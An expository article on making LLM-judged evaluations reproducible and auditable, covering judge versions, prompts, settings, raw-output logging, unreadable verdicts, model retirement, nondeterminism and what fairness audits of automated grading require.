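# Reproducible and Auditable LLM-Judged Evaluation, and How It Supports Fairness Audits

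## What an LLM-judged evaluation is and what an audit of it asks

In an LLM-judged evaluation, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, grades written answers. The answers usually come from other language models, and the grades are used to compare those models. Such automated grading is increasingly central to how organisations measure AI, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Language models also grade people's work. For example, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies judges that score students' solutions to mathematics problems.

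Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had language models grade chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and compared the results with human votes. GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

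An auditor of such an evaluation checks whether the grades support the conclusions people draw from them. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 written answers pass or fail, half of them written by native speakers of the language and half by non-native speakers. The judge passes 310 of the 500 native speakers (62%) and 280 of the 500 non-native speakers (56%). One reader concludes that the judge is biased against non-native speakers, another that the native speakers wrote better answers, and a third that the gap would vanish if the judge graded everything again. We can't tell from the percentages alone which of them is right.

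### From an answer to a score

*Model Grading*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, describes how a judge model grades an answer. The software fills a template with the question, the candidate answer, a criterion (say, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France) and instructions for the judge. The default instructions tell the judge to reason first and then finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The judge returns text, which is its raw output. The software uses a search pattern to find the last grade in that text and takes its letter as the verdict. Taking the last grade matters because a candidate answer may itself contain "GRADE: C", and the judge may repeat it while reasoning.

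The software then combines the verdicts into a score, and its rule for unreadable outputs can change the result. If the pattern finds no grade in the judge's output, Inspect leaves that item out of the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of four items: one correct, one incorrect, one lost to a software error and one with an unreadable grade. The reported accuracy is 50%, since only the first two items count. Now suppose that, among the 1,000 answers, the judge's output was unreadable for 5 from native speakers and 25 from non-native speakers. Leaving these out gives pass rates of 62.6% and 58.9%, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. Counting them as fails gives a gap of 6 points from the same judge outputs.

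Defaults elsewhere in the pipeline matter just as much. In Inspect, if the evaluator names no judge model, the model under test grades its own answers. So "the judge" has to mean more than a model's name. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, applies validation to the complete instrument: model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words) and the threshold for a pass. Evidence that one combination grades well does not automatically apply to another.

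Judges work in two main ways. In pointwise judging, the judge gives a single answer a score or a pass. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues pointed out drawbacks of both. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), while pointwise scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. Popular leaderboards avoid the growth in pairs by comparing every system with the same opponent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes two of them. AlpacaEval 2 compares each system's answers to 805 prompts with those of one fixed GPT-4 model, and Arena-Hard does the same with 500 prompts and an older GPT-4. Each system's score is the share of comparisons it wins, and the systems are ranked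 by score.

Many pointwise judges also get a rubric, a written scoring standard. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) uses the term for the official answer plus, where the examiners publish them, explicit criteria with defined levels. Lin had six judge configurations grade AI-written answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then tested the effect of removing parts of the rubric on twelve of the questions. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from who graded them. Agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. The test covered only twelve questions and involved no human graders, but it suggests that an auditor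 who gets the criteria without the official answer may lack the part of the rubric that contributes most to agreement between judges.

### Three levels of repetition

"We repeated the evaluation" can describe three quite different amounts of work, depending on where in the pipeline the repetition starts.

| Level | What stays fixed | What happens again | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Answers and verdicts | Exclusions, averages, statistical tests | Whether the reported numbers follow from the verdicts |
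| Rejudging | Answers | Grading, and everything after it | Whether the verdicts are stable, and whether another judge would agree |
| Regenerating | Questions | Answering, grading, and everything after | Whether a conclusion about the systems holds for new answers |

Recomputing the results requires the least information. The data released with *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) include combined GPT-4o scores and analysis scripts. These are enough to redo the reported analysis but not to rerun the judge exactly, because the file lacks the model version and settings for each call. If the evaluators also kept the judge's raw outputs, an auditor can extract the verdicts again and would notice the 30 unreadable outputs among the 1,000.

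Rejudging also requires the saved answers. Inspect stores them in a log, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how an evaluator can later grade the same log with the same judge or a different one, by default adding the new scores beside the old. However, Inspect's default templates put a fresh random code into every grading request to stop candidate answers from forging the markers that separate the parts of the prompt. The judge therefore never receives exactly the same prompt twice, and UK AISI warns that grading a log again may not reproduce the original grades. If a verdict changes, an auditor cannot tell whether the new code or the judge's own variability caused it.

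Regenerating the answers tests the most of an evaluation, but the results are the hardest to interpret. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation of models on 421 programming problems by having them write new answers. For one model, the share of answers that were not valid Python rose from 0.42% to 66.9%, yet its score from the judge fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. The score fell so little partly because the scoring rule credits a problem if the judge approves at least one of 32 attempts, but the judge also approved about 61% of the invalid answers. Neither recomputing the original score nor rejudging the original answers, nearly all of which were valid, would have revealed the problem. Even the regenerated score looked normal until Fetanat ran a simple syntax check alongside it. Why so many of the new answers were invalid remains unknown, because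 the records of the original model files and serving setup were incomplete.

When people wrote the work being judged, regenerating it would mean asking the 1,000 writers to write again. By then they will have learned something or grown tired of the question. So an auditor of the pass rates will mostly have to rely on recomputing and rejudging.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three standards for how closely results must match, which are independent of the levels above. Bitwise replay requires all tokens (the word fragments in which models write) to be identical. Task-level reproducibility lets the wording differ as long as the outcome stays within a tolerance set for the task. Statistical reproducibility requires only that overall figures agree within a stated interval. The choice of standard matters to the people whose answers are graded. If a second grading turns 20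 passes into fails and 20 fails into passes, the overall pass rate is unchanged, but 40 writers have a different result.

### Repeatable, checkable, consistent, correct

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) defines *reproducibility* as the ability of others to repeat the process and arrive at consistent results and conclusions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) uses narrower terms for published research. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials and "replicated" when the team develops its own materials. ACM swapped the two words that year, so older computing papers may use them the other way round.

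An evaluation is *auditable* if someone can trace a score back through the steps that led to it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures auditability by checking whether each output could be parsed, what the software did when it could not, and which intermediate verdicts came before the final one. An evaluation can be auditable without being reproducible. If a provider retires the judge model, a complete log still lets an auditor inspect every verdict, though nobody can produce them again. The reverse is also possible, since a grading service with a secret prompt might return the same verdict every time and leave an outsider nothing to inspect.

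*Reliability* is consistency across repetitions of a measurement. The idea comes from the testing of people. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American professional standards for tests, treats differences between qualified raters as a source of error. *Validity* is whether the scores mean what their users take them to mean. Chehbouni and colleagues, following a long tradition in measurement theory, stress that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context, not to the test itself. They complain that researchers often treat an LLM judge as permanently validated and apply it to new tasks.

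A judge can be highly reliable and still wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored at least 0.95 for agreement with themselves across repeated runs but had a severe position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When each pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased judge would have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, and so would one that passed or failed answers solely by whether they exceeded 300 words.

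Rerunning the judge more times cannot expose an error of this sort, because the error repeats too. Finding it requires information from outside the judge. Lin used a simple check of this kind, adding blank answer sheets and sheets with the official answers to the grading. The blank sheets scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. This checks the judges at the two ends of the scale, but not on the answers in between, where most disputes over a pass mark arise.

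### Fair to whom?

When the judge ranks AI systems, fairness means that a system's rank depends on the quality of its answers and not on factors such as their position in the prompt or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favour their own answers. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but the data were too limited to establish a real self-preference. An unfair ranking harms the developers of the disfavoured systems and anyone who picks a model by its rank.

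When the judge grades people's writing, fairness means that the verdict does not depend on who the writer is. Educational testing has long required this. The National Academies' *Tests as Measurements* holds tests that decide promotion or graduation to professional standards of reliability, validity and fairness. The 2014 revision of the American testing standards put fairness among its foundations, alongside reliability and validity, according to *Major Changes in the 2014 Standards* by its co-chairs, Plake and Wise. There is reason to expect automated graders to be unfair, because content moderation tools have known biases against Black and queer online communities, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out.

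Evidence about one sort of fairness does not establish the other. Chatbots mostly write in the same polished standard English, so a judge might treat them all equally and still mark down a student who writes in a dialect. Chance errors also matter more for a student than for an AI system. An AI system's rank averages over hundreds of verdicts, so isolated mistakes tend to cancel out. A student may get only one verdict, and Ayyagari found that some verdicts change between runs even when the judge's version and settings stay the same.

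Most LLM judges can give a reason for their verdicts, which Zheng and colleagues counted among the advantages of the method because explanations make the outputs "interpretable". But a readable explanation makes a verdict interpretable in a useful sense only if the verdict depended on the stated reason. If the judge fails an answer for lack of evidence, adding good evidence should tend to change the verdict, and changing the writer's name should not. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that an LLM reviewing research packages flagged one type of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, yet did not lower the corresponding score as far as its rubric prescribed. The paper suggests letting the model list its findings and having ordinary software calculate the grade from them. This would ensure that the grade follows from the findings, but would not show what led the model to those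 findings.

The reader who suspects bias in the 62% and 56% could mean several things, and each calls for different evidence. To check that the gap is calculated correctly, an auditor needs the stored verdicts, the writers' groups and the unreadable outputs. To find out whether the gap would appear again if the answers were regraded, the auditor needs the exact inputs and settings, and repeated runs. To test whether the judge reacts to the writer's background, the auditor needs versions of the same answer that differ only in signs of that background, again with repeat runs, because a verdict may change by chance. To decide whether the failed answers deserved to fail, the auditor needs a standard outside the judge, such as careful human grading. The general question is which records and repeat runs each claim about fairness needs, and which claims no records or repeat runs can settle.

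## What has to be recorded for others to repeat and check an evaluation

Most published evaluations do not come with enough information for anyone else to repeat them. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 that evaluate systems built from several steps, such as chatbots that look up documents before answering, agents that use software tools, and chains of prompts. They looked for eight things that someone would need to rerun each evaluation:

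- the prompts that produced the answers
- the prompts or criteria for the judge
- the judge's configuration (model, version, settings and decision rule)
- the collection of documents the system searched, in a fixed version
- the tools the system could use
- intermediate traces, such as logged search results, tool calls and plans
- the evaluation protocol, meaning the metrics and how the evaluators combined them
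- randomness controls, such as the number of runs or a fixed seed (the number that starts a random number generator, so that the same seed repeats the same "random" choices)

The auditors marked each of the eight items as present, partial or missing, and treated unclear cases as missing. A paper that named its judge without giving the settings counted as partial. Randomness controls were missing from 75% of the papers, intermediate traces from 61%, judge prompts from 37% and the judge's configuration from 27%. On average, a paper had 3.2 of the eight items fully present, even with linked code repositories taken into account.

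Two annotators working independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on these labels. This is good agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. However, the appendix describes double coding only for a subset of 20 papers, so the figure does not directly cover the other 35. Most disagreements were about whether something was partial or missing.

Pattnayak and Bhatia also picked the most serious obstacle in each paper. It was missing prompts for generating the answers in 40% of papers and an unclear judging setup in 25%. Uncontrolled randomness was the most common gap, but it was the main obstacle in only 10%. This makes sense because someone can still run the evaluation without the seed and get a somewhat different result, but they would have to make up a missing prompt.

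The audit attempted to reconstruct 20 of the evaluations from the published papers and their appendices, and succeeded for only two. An evaluation counted as a success only if its model configuration, prompts, settings, searched documents and evaluation protocol were all fully specified. The attempt excluded external code, so some of the 18 failures might be possible to rebuild from a repository. Nobody reran the systems, so the study does not show how much the scores would have changed. Even the two successes are doubtful. According to the audit's own breakdown, none of the 20 fully specified its base model, its settings or its generation prompts, which should rule out any success under the stated criterion.

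One of the failures is G-Eval, a 2023 LLM-judge method that grades generated text with GPT models. Pattnayak and Bhatia found that the G-Eval paper named GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without exact versions, described the rubric without a definitive prompt template, and gave sampling settings but no seed.

Records outside research papers are no better. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other sources. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for a minimal set of settings. For ordinary benchmarks, the set includes only the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the maximum output length. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the model's developer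 and an outside evaluator had published results. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the minimal settings on average, and the developers reported none.

This check is lenient because it leaves out seeds, hardware and whether the computation was deterministic, so even the remaining 3.5% may not be repeatable. It also covers only the settings of the model under test. When a language model does the grading, evaluators need to record the same details for the judge too.

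### One judgement, field by field

Suppose an auditor of the 1,000 pass-or-fail answers looks up answer 417. A non-native speaker wrote it, and it is one of the 30 for which the judge's output was unreadable. The complete record of its judgement might look like this (the values are invented).

| Field | Answer 417 | What nobody can find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item and answer identifiers | Question 12, answer 417, and a hash (a short code computed from the text) | Whether two verdicts concern the same answer |
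| Full rendered prompt | The exact text that went to the judge | Whether the judge saw the writer's name, or only part of the answer |
| Rubric version | Version 3, with an official answer | Whether all writers faced the same standard |
| Judge snapshot | The model's dated version | Whether a different verdict next month comes from a different model |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 300 tokens of output, no seed | Whether the judge had room to finish, and how much chance entered its wording |
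| Order of answers | Not applicable (in pairwise judging: "417 first") | Whether an answer won because of its position |
| Raw output | Two paragraphs that stop in the middle of a sentence | Whether the software read the verdict correctly |
| Returned reasoning | "The second claim lacks evidence, and the" | Whether the judge's reasons match its verdicts |
| Parsed verdict | None found | Whether the reported pass rates are correct |
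| Retries and failures | First call timed out, second returned text | Whether technical failures affect one group more than another |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02 UTC | Whether verdicts shifted at a particular moment, such as a provider's update |
| Code version | The identifier of one saved state of the code | Which rules extracted the verdicts and handled the missing ones |

With this record, the auditor can work out why answer 417 has no verdict. The judge's text breaks off mid-sentence and the limit was 300 tokens, so it probably ran out of room before writing a grade. If this judge writes longer comments on answers with more language errors, it will reach the limit more often when grading non-native speakers. That could explain why 25 of the 30 unreadable outputs are for their answers. To check this, the auditor needs the raw outputs, the limit, and identifiers that link each answer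 to its writer's group. If the record contained only "no verdict", the auditor couldn't tell whether the cause was the limit, a refusal, a formatting error or a lost connection.

The rendered prompt is the text the judge receives after the software fills in the template. Storing the template and the answers separately does not fully replace storing the rendered prompt, because the software might shorten a long answer or include a page header with the student's name, and the template would not show either. The template also would not show the random code that Inspect adds to each grading request.

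The record has to include the judge's full text as well as the verdict, because the search pattern that extracts the verdict can miss it. If the judge had written "Overall grade: pass" where the pattern expected "GRADE: C", the record would show no verdict for an answer that the judge had passed. An auditor with the raw text can correct the pattern and extract all 1,000 verdicts again without paying for new judgements. The judge's reasoning is worth storing in its own field because some services return it separately from the final answer, and a student who appeals will want to know the stated reason for failing.

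Retries can change the answer that the judge grades. In Inspect, a failed request to the judge can become a scoring error, and evaluators can choose to rerun an item after an error. UK AISI notes that this rerun includes the evaluated model's generation, so a network fault on the judge's side can replace the original answer with a new one. Unless the record includes the failed attempt, an auditor can't tell that this happened. An unreadable grade does not trigger a rerun, so it shows up differently in the results.

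Inspect can log an identifier for the saved version of the code and a flag showing whether anyone had changed the code since that save. If the flag is on, the identified version is not exactly the code that ran.

### What the existing formats capture

Pattnayak and Bhatia turned their audit into a reporting card with ten fields, for the eight things they looked for plus the system type and base model. An evaluator who filled it in properly would record the judge's version and decision procedure, the prompts, the seeds and the number of runs. That would have supplied most of what they found missing in G-Eval. But the card describes the evaluation as a whole, so it would not contain the prompt or verdict for answer 417.

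*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, is much broader. It has 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the evaluation criteria, the testing of early versions of the judge, the final setup, and the evaluation of the judge itself. Some questions cover technical details, including the model's version, the date of access, the settings, the structure of the prompt and how the final score is calculated. Others cover matters that no software log would contain, such as whose values the criteria embed, how the task affects different populations, and what harm wrong results could cause. In the running example, the evaluators would have to think about non-native speakers before anyone noticed a gap in pass rates. But their answers would be prose, and although one question covers whether they present unaggregated results, answering "yes" would not supply the 1,000 verdicts.

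In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) designed a file format that software can read, with a shared repository that already covers more than 22,000 models. To show why a score needs context, they cite published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The difference came from the evaluation software. Each run gets a file with its source, model, settings and scores. An optional second file has a line for each item, with the input, the output, how the software extracted the answer, and the score.

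In this format, "output" means the output of the model under test. The run's file can optionally record the LLM judge's model and prompt template, but the lines for individual items have no dedicated field for what the judge wrote. Evaluators can put the judge's text in an optional metadata field, but each may label it differently. They cannot add a new main field because the format does not permit unlisted ones.

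Batzner and colleagues kept the required fields to a minimum so that incomplete results could still enter the repository. Averaged over the 31 source formats in the collection, only 23% of results include a temperature, so a repository that required a full judgement record would have started out almost empty. However, with so few required fields, a file can pass the format's checks and still lack the information needed to rerun the judge.

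Converting logs into a shared format can also alter the results. When an Inspect log has no score for an item, the converter that Batzner and colleagues describe compares the answer with the reference answer instead, so an item that the judge never graded could end up with a score. Their converter for another tool, lm-evaluation-harness, enters a score of zero and marks the item incorrect if it finds no numeric score. Treating the 30 unreadable outputs that way would count them as fails and give the wider of the two possible gaps in pass rates. An auditor should therefore ask for the original logs as well as the converted ones.

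Inspect's log comes closest to a full judgement record, since the software writes it while the evaluation runs. It includes the task, the dataset, the software versions, the settings, the start time and a trace of each item. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* lists five parts of a stored score: the value, the text extracted from the answer, an explanation that may contain the judge's full output, a standard reason (such as why an item went unscored), and any other metadata. UK AISI explains that when several judges vote as a panel, the metadata also includes the individual votes. Without these, a reader couldn't tell a 2–1 pass from a 3–0 pass, because both give the same final score.

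Only the value is required, however, so a custom scoring function can return just "I" for incorrect, and Inspect will accept it. The auditor also needs the whole log. Inspect can load only the header, which leaves out every individual item, and it can store repeated text once as an attachment, which the auditor has to expand to see the full content.

| | *ReproEvalCard* | *LLJ Cards* | *Every Eval Ever* | Inspect log |
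|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The evaluation | The evaluation | Each run, and optionally each item | Each run and each item |
| Judge's model and prompt | Yes | Yes | Optional | Depends on the scoring function |
| Judge's raw output | No dedicated field | No | No dedicated field | Optional |
| Failed or unreadable verdicts | No dedicated field | In prose, under limitations | Optional error field | Errors and optional reasons |
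| Repeat runs | Number of runs | Whether anyone tested reliability | A separate file for each run | Numbered repetitions |
| Writer's group or language | No | In prose, under affected populations | Optional metadata | Optional metadata |

An evaluator needs both the cards and the logs because they record different information. A log can show that the judge failed answer 417 under version 3 of the rubric, but the card explains why the evaluators thought version 3 was a sensible standard.

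### What a fairness audit needs in addition

None of these formats requires the information an auditor needs to test the judge for unequal treatment. Their designers mostly had in mind benchmarks for AI systems, where no person wrote the answers. To test how the judge treats the 1,000 writers, the auditor needs at least three additions to the record.

**The record should contain every repeated verdict, each with its own run number.** If the judge fails an answer once, nobody knows whether it would do so again. If it grades the answer five times and passes it three times, a card that lists only "five runs" does not show that the verdict changed. An average can hide changes too, since an average of 3 on a five-point scale could come from five 3s or from 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, for the company's own evaluation software, has an optional field for the run number,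 but the software averages the repeats of each problem before analysing them.

*Every Eval Ever* separates repeated runs by giving each one a unique identifier, but auditors have to work out whether those runs used the same settings. That may be impossible when most files don't even record the temperature.

**Group and language labels.** The comparison of 62% and 56% depends on knowing who is a native speaker. The evaluators should record each label and where it came from, since a writer's own statement and a guess based on a surname are very different evidence. It makes sense to store the labels apart from the judge's input and link them through the answer identifiers, which keeps the labels out of the prompt and makes it easier to protect the writers' privacy.

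Language labels cause problems even for whole scores. In July 2026 the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* listed 79 open comments on the *Every Eval Ever* format, which the coalition maintains. One comment concerns a multilingual benchmark that has a score for each language and an average over all of them. The format has no clean way to distinguish the average from the individual language scores, so someone who pooled these scores to compare languages could mistake the average for another language's score.

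If an auditor has the judge grade the same student's answer under two names, the records need to show that both versions come from that answer and exactly what differs between them. The identifiers in existing formats are not designed for this. *Every Eval Ever* has an optional hash for matching items across files, but it covers only the question and the reference answer. If the student's text is in the output field, both versions get the same hash, so the hash doesn't show that the name changed.

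### When nobody can run the judge again

Keeping records cannot bring back a proprietary judge that the provider has changed or retired. Pattnayak and Bhatia concede that their card cannot guarantee reproducibility without access to the model. Chehbouni and colleagues call exact replication "inherently difficult" for judges that rely on proprietary models. Their cards include a question about whether the evaluators offer an open-source alternative.

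The objection is right about rejudging, but much of an audit does not require running the judge. Batzner and colleagues showed how much stored outputs can reveal in a related setting. They reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared their results with the published records item by item. They could not compare the results on one benchmark because the order of the data had changed, so the same procedure selected different examples. On another, the published answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but nonzero scores. On a third, about 92% of the individual scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary random variation in the models' answers.

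All three cases would have looked like the same failure to reproduce a number if only the overall scores had been available. The stored outputs made it possible to distinguish a data error and a serving fault from what was probably chance. Where details of how the model ran were missing, however, Batzner and colleagues could find a discrepancy but not explain it. Their comparison covered models taking tests, but an auditor can check a judge's records for mismatched items and empty outputs in the same way.

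So if the judge of the 1,000 answers disappeared tomorrow, an auditor with complete records could still do a lot:

- recalculate both pass rates under different rules for unreadable outputs
- read the 30 unreadable outputs and see how many broke off at the token limit
- search the prompts for names and other clues to the writer's background
- have people grade the same answers without knowing who wrote them, and see whether the judge's disagreements with them fall more on one group

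A different judge could also grade the answers, but its verdicts would be evidence about that judge. If it passed answer 417, that would not show that the original judge was going to fail it.

If the judge were no longer available, evaluators could not tell from a single stored verdict per answer how often it would have given a different verdict on the same answer, or what verdict it would have given with a different name at the top of the page. Answering either question requires new verdicts from the same judge. Evaluators who expect questions about fairness therefore have to run the repeats and the altered versions while the judge is still available, and store those verdicts with the originals.

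## Keeping the judge the same: model version, instructions and computation

To repeat a grading exactly, evaluators need the same model, the same input and the same calculations in the same order. They choose the model and write the input, but if a company hosts the judge, that company controls the calculations and can withdraw the model.

### Versions and retirement dates

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. The shorter name gpt-4o-mini is an alias, and the provider may switch it to a newer version. Suppose the evaluators of the 1,000 answers grade the native speakers in March and the non-native speakers in April, and the alias moves to a stricter version in between. The change will lower the non-native speakers' pass rate even if neither version treats the two groups differently. Using a snapshot prevents this. Grading the answers in random order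 also helps, because a change of version then affects both groups about equally.

Ayyagari called the judges by alias but checked that the version reported by the service stayed the same throughout. That protects the study, but anyone who uses the same alias a year later may get a different model. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro snapshot, but the hosting platform withdrew the older one during the study. Ayyagari instead compared two versions of another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Switching between them reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of ranked models, so an unnoticed update could change a leaderboard.

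Some providers publish retirement dates. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, and warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. The actual notice can be shorter than promised. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement.

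An alias that still works after its snapshot closes must point to a different model, so switching to it changes the judge. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its August 2025 snapshot closed, and whether it was safe to switch to it. OpenAI's list shows both closing on 11 December 2026. If the alias had stayed available, the developer's software would have kept running, but with a different model as the judge.

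The GPT-5 snapshot with the same version date also shuts down on 11 December. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) used it to write test cases for software specifications. After that day, nobody will be able to rerun the study through OpenAI's standard service, though the company says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

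OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its evaluation tools and for a feature that stored users' prompts on its servers. Evaluators should therefore keep their own copy of the judge's instructions.

### Instructions, settings and the format of the verdict

Small changes to the instructions can change the verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two judging prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One began by telling the model that it was an impartial judge. The other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times with each prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the majority verdict differed between the two prompts.

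This was a small study, and there are reasons to expect a lower figure elsewhere. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers close in quality, and the step-by-step instructions changed more than the wording. Chance may also account for some of the five. If a judge prefers each answer about half the time, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt can easily produce different majorities. To separate the effect of chance from that of the prompt change, an evaluator would also have to compare repeated sets of runs with the same wording.

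Evaluators should treat a reworded prompt as a new judge. If they improve the instructions halfway through the 1,000 answers, they should regrade the first half. They could also grade a sample with two reasonable wordings before they begin. If the gap between native and non-native speakers appears under only one wording, it may come from the phrasing of the instructions.

The temperature and the seed limit randomness in the judge's output. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and choosing one. At temperature zero, it always chooses the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random, with better odds for higher scores, and the seed determines the draws.

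Not every hosted model accepts these settings. Ayyagari could set the temperature to 0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Yagubyan could do so for the two OpenAI judges. Newer models have since replaced many of these. OpenAI recommends replacing both of Yagubyan's judges with GPT-6 Luna, and an evaluator would need to check its documentation before assuming it accepts the same settings. The judgement record should distinguish between "temperature 0" and "the service does not allow a temperature", since a blank field could mean either.

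The required format of the judge's verdict also matters. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the judges wrote an explanation followed by A, B or "tie", and software searched the text for the verdict. This failed for about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs and almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Explanations for this task usually take a few hundred tokens, but Gemini sometimes repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, before giving a verdict. Ayyagari had set Gemini to the smallest amount of reasoning it allows, and thinks a normal amount would probably have prevented the problem. The 24% failure rate therefore applies to this configuration rather than to Gemini in general.

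Ayyagari solved the problem with structured output. The service had to return the explanation and the verdict in separate fields, and the verdict could only be A, B or "tie". In the main study, at least 99.8% of the verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. The explanation still came first, so the judge could reason before giving a verdict.

With structured output, a model that repeats itself in the explanation field can still reach its output limit before giving a verdict. There is also evidence that a strict format can change how well models reason, so it might change their verdicts. Evaluators should choose the format before they start and keep it throughout.

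Ayyagari also stopped the grading if more than 1% of the verdicts in a run were unreadable. With 30 of the 1,000 outputs unreadable (3%), this rule would have stopped the grading before anyone calculated the pass rates. The evaluators could then have raised the 300-token limit and graded all 1,000 answers again under the same conditions.

### Keeping a copy of the judge

Evaluators can avoid retirement dates by using an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. No vendor can change or withdraw a downloaded copy. If a student appeals against a grade two years later, the same model can grade the answer again.

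The weights alone don't guarantee the same results, because software and hardware also affect the computation. A useful archive therefore also records the software versions, settings and type of chip. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that reconstructing how developers made a model also requires the training data and code. Without them, an auditor can repeatedly demonstrate that an archived judge marks down dialect but may never find out where the bias came from.

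The strongest models are usually hosted, and a stronger judge may notice errors that a weaker one misses. Repeatability is little reason to accept many more wrong verdicts. But a hosted model isn't necessarily the better judge for a particular task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes found a severe position bias in two very consistent judges, one open-weight and one hosted.

The best way to choose between an open-weight judge and a hosted one is to have people grade a sample of the answers and see how often each judge agrees with them. If the open-weight model does about as well, being able to archive it is a good reason to choose it. If it does clearly worse, the evaluators can use the hosted judge for the official verdicts and have the open-weight model grade the same answers too. Later auditors could then still run the open-weight model, and would have a record of how often it agreed with the official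 judge.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model often produces different text from the same input even at temperature zero, where it makes no random choices and its output should not vary. Verdicts in Ayyagari's study changed in this way. Yagubyan also found some changes at temperature zero, though fewer than at the default setting. Answer order may have caused some of these, because the comparisons shuffled which answer came first and at least one of the judges tended to prefer the first answer.

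Part of the explanation is that computers round. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with 0.1 and 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros). An ordinary computer number keeps about 16 significant digits. The exact sum of 0.1 and 1e20 has 22, so the computer rounds it to 1e20 and the 0.1 disappears. The order of the calculation therefore matters:

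- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

A language model scores the next token by adding up long lists of numbers many times, usually with only a few digits of precision. Changing the order of the additions can therefore change the scores slightly.

The same calculation on the same graphics chip (GPU) is usually repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test that multiplies the same two large matrices on a GPU repeatedly, and every result is identical down to the last bit. This shows that a common explanation for why the order of additions changes is incomplete. According to that explanation, a GPU does many additions at once, and their order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

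Servers group requests from different users into batches because this is much faster than handling them one by one, and the batch size varies with how busy the service is. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes the article's conclusion that this variation in batch size is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying outputs. The effect occurs on other kinds of chips as well as GPUs.

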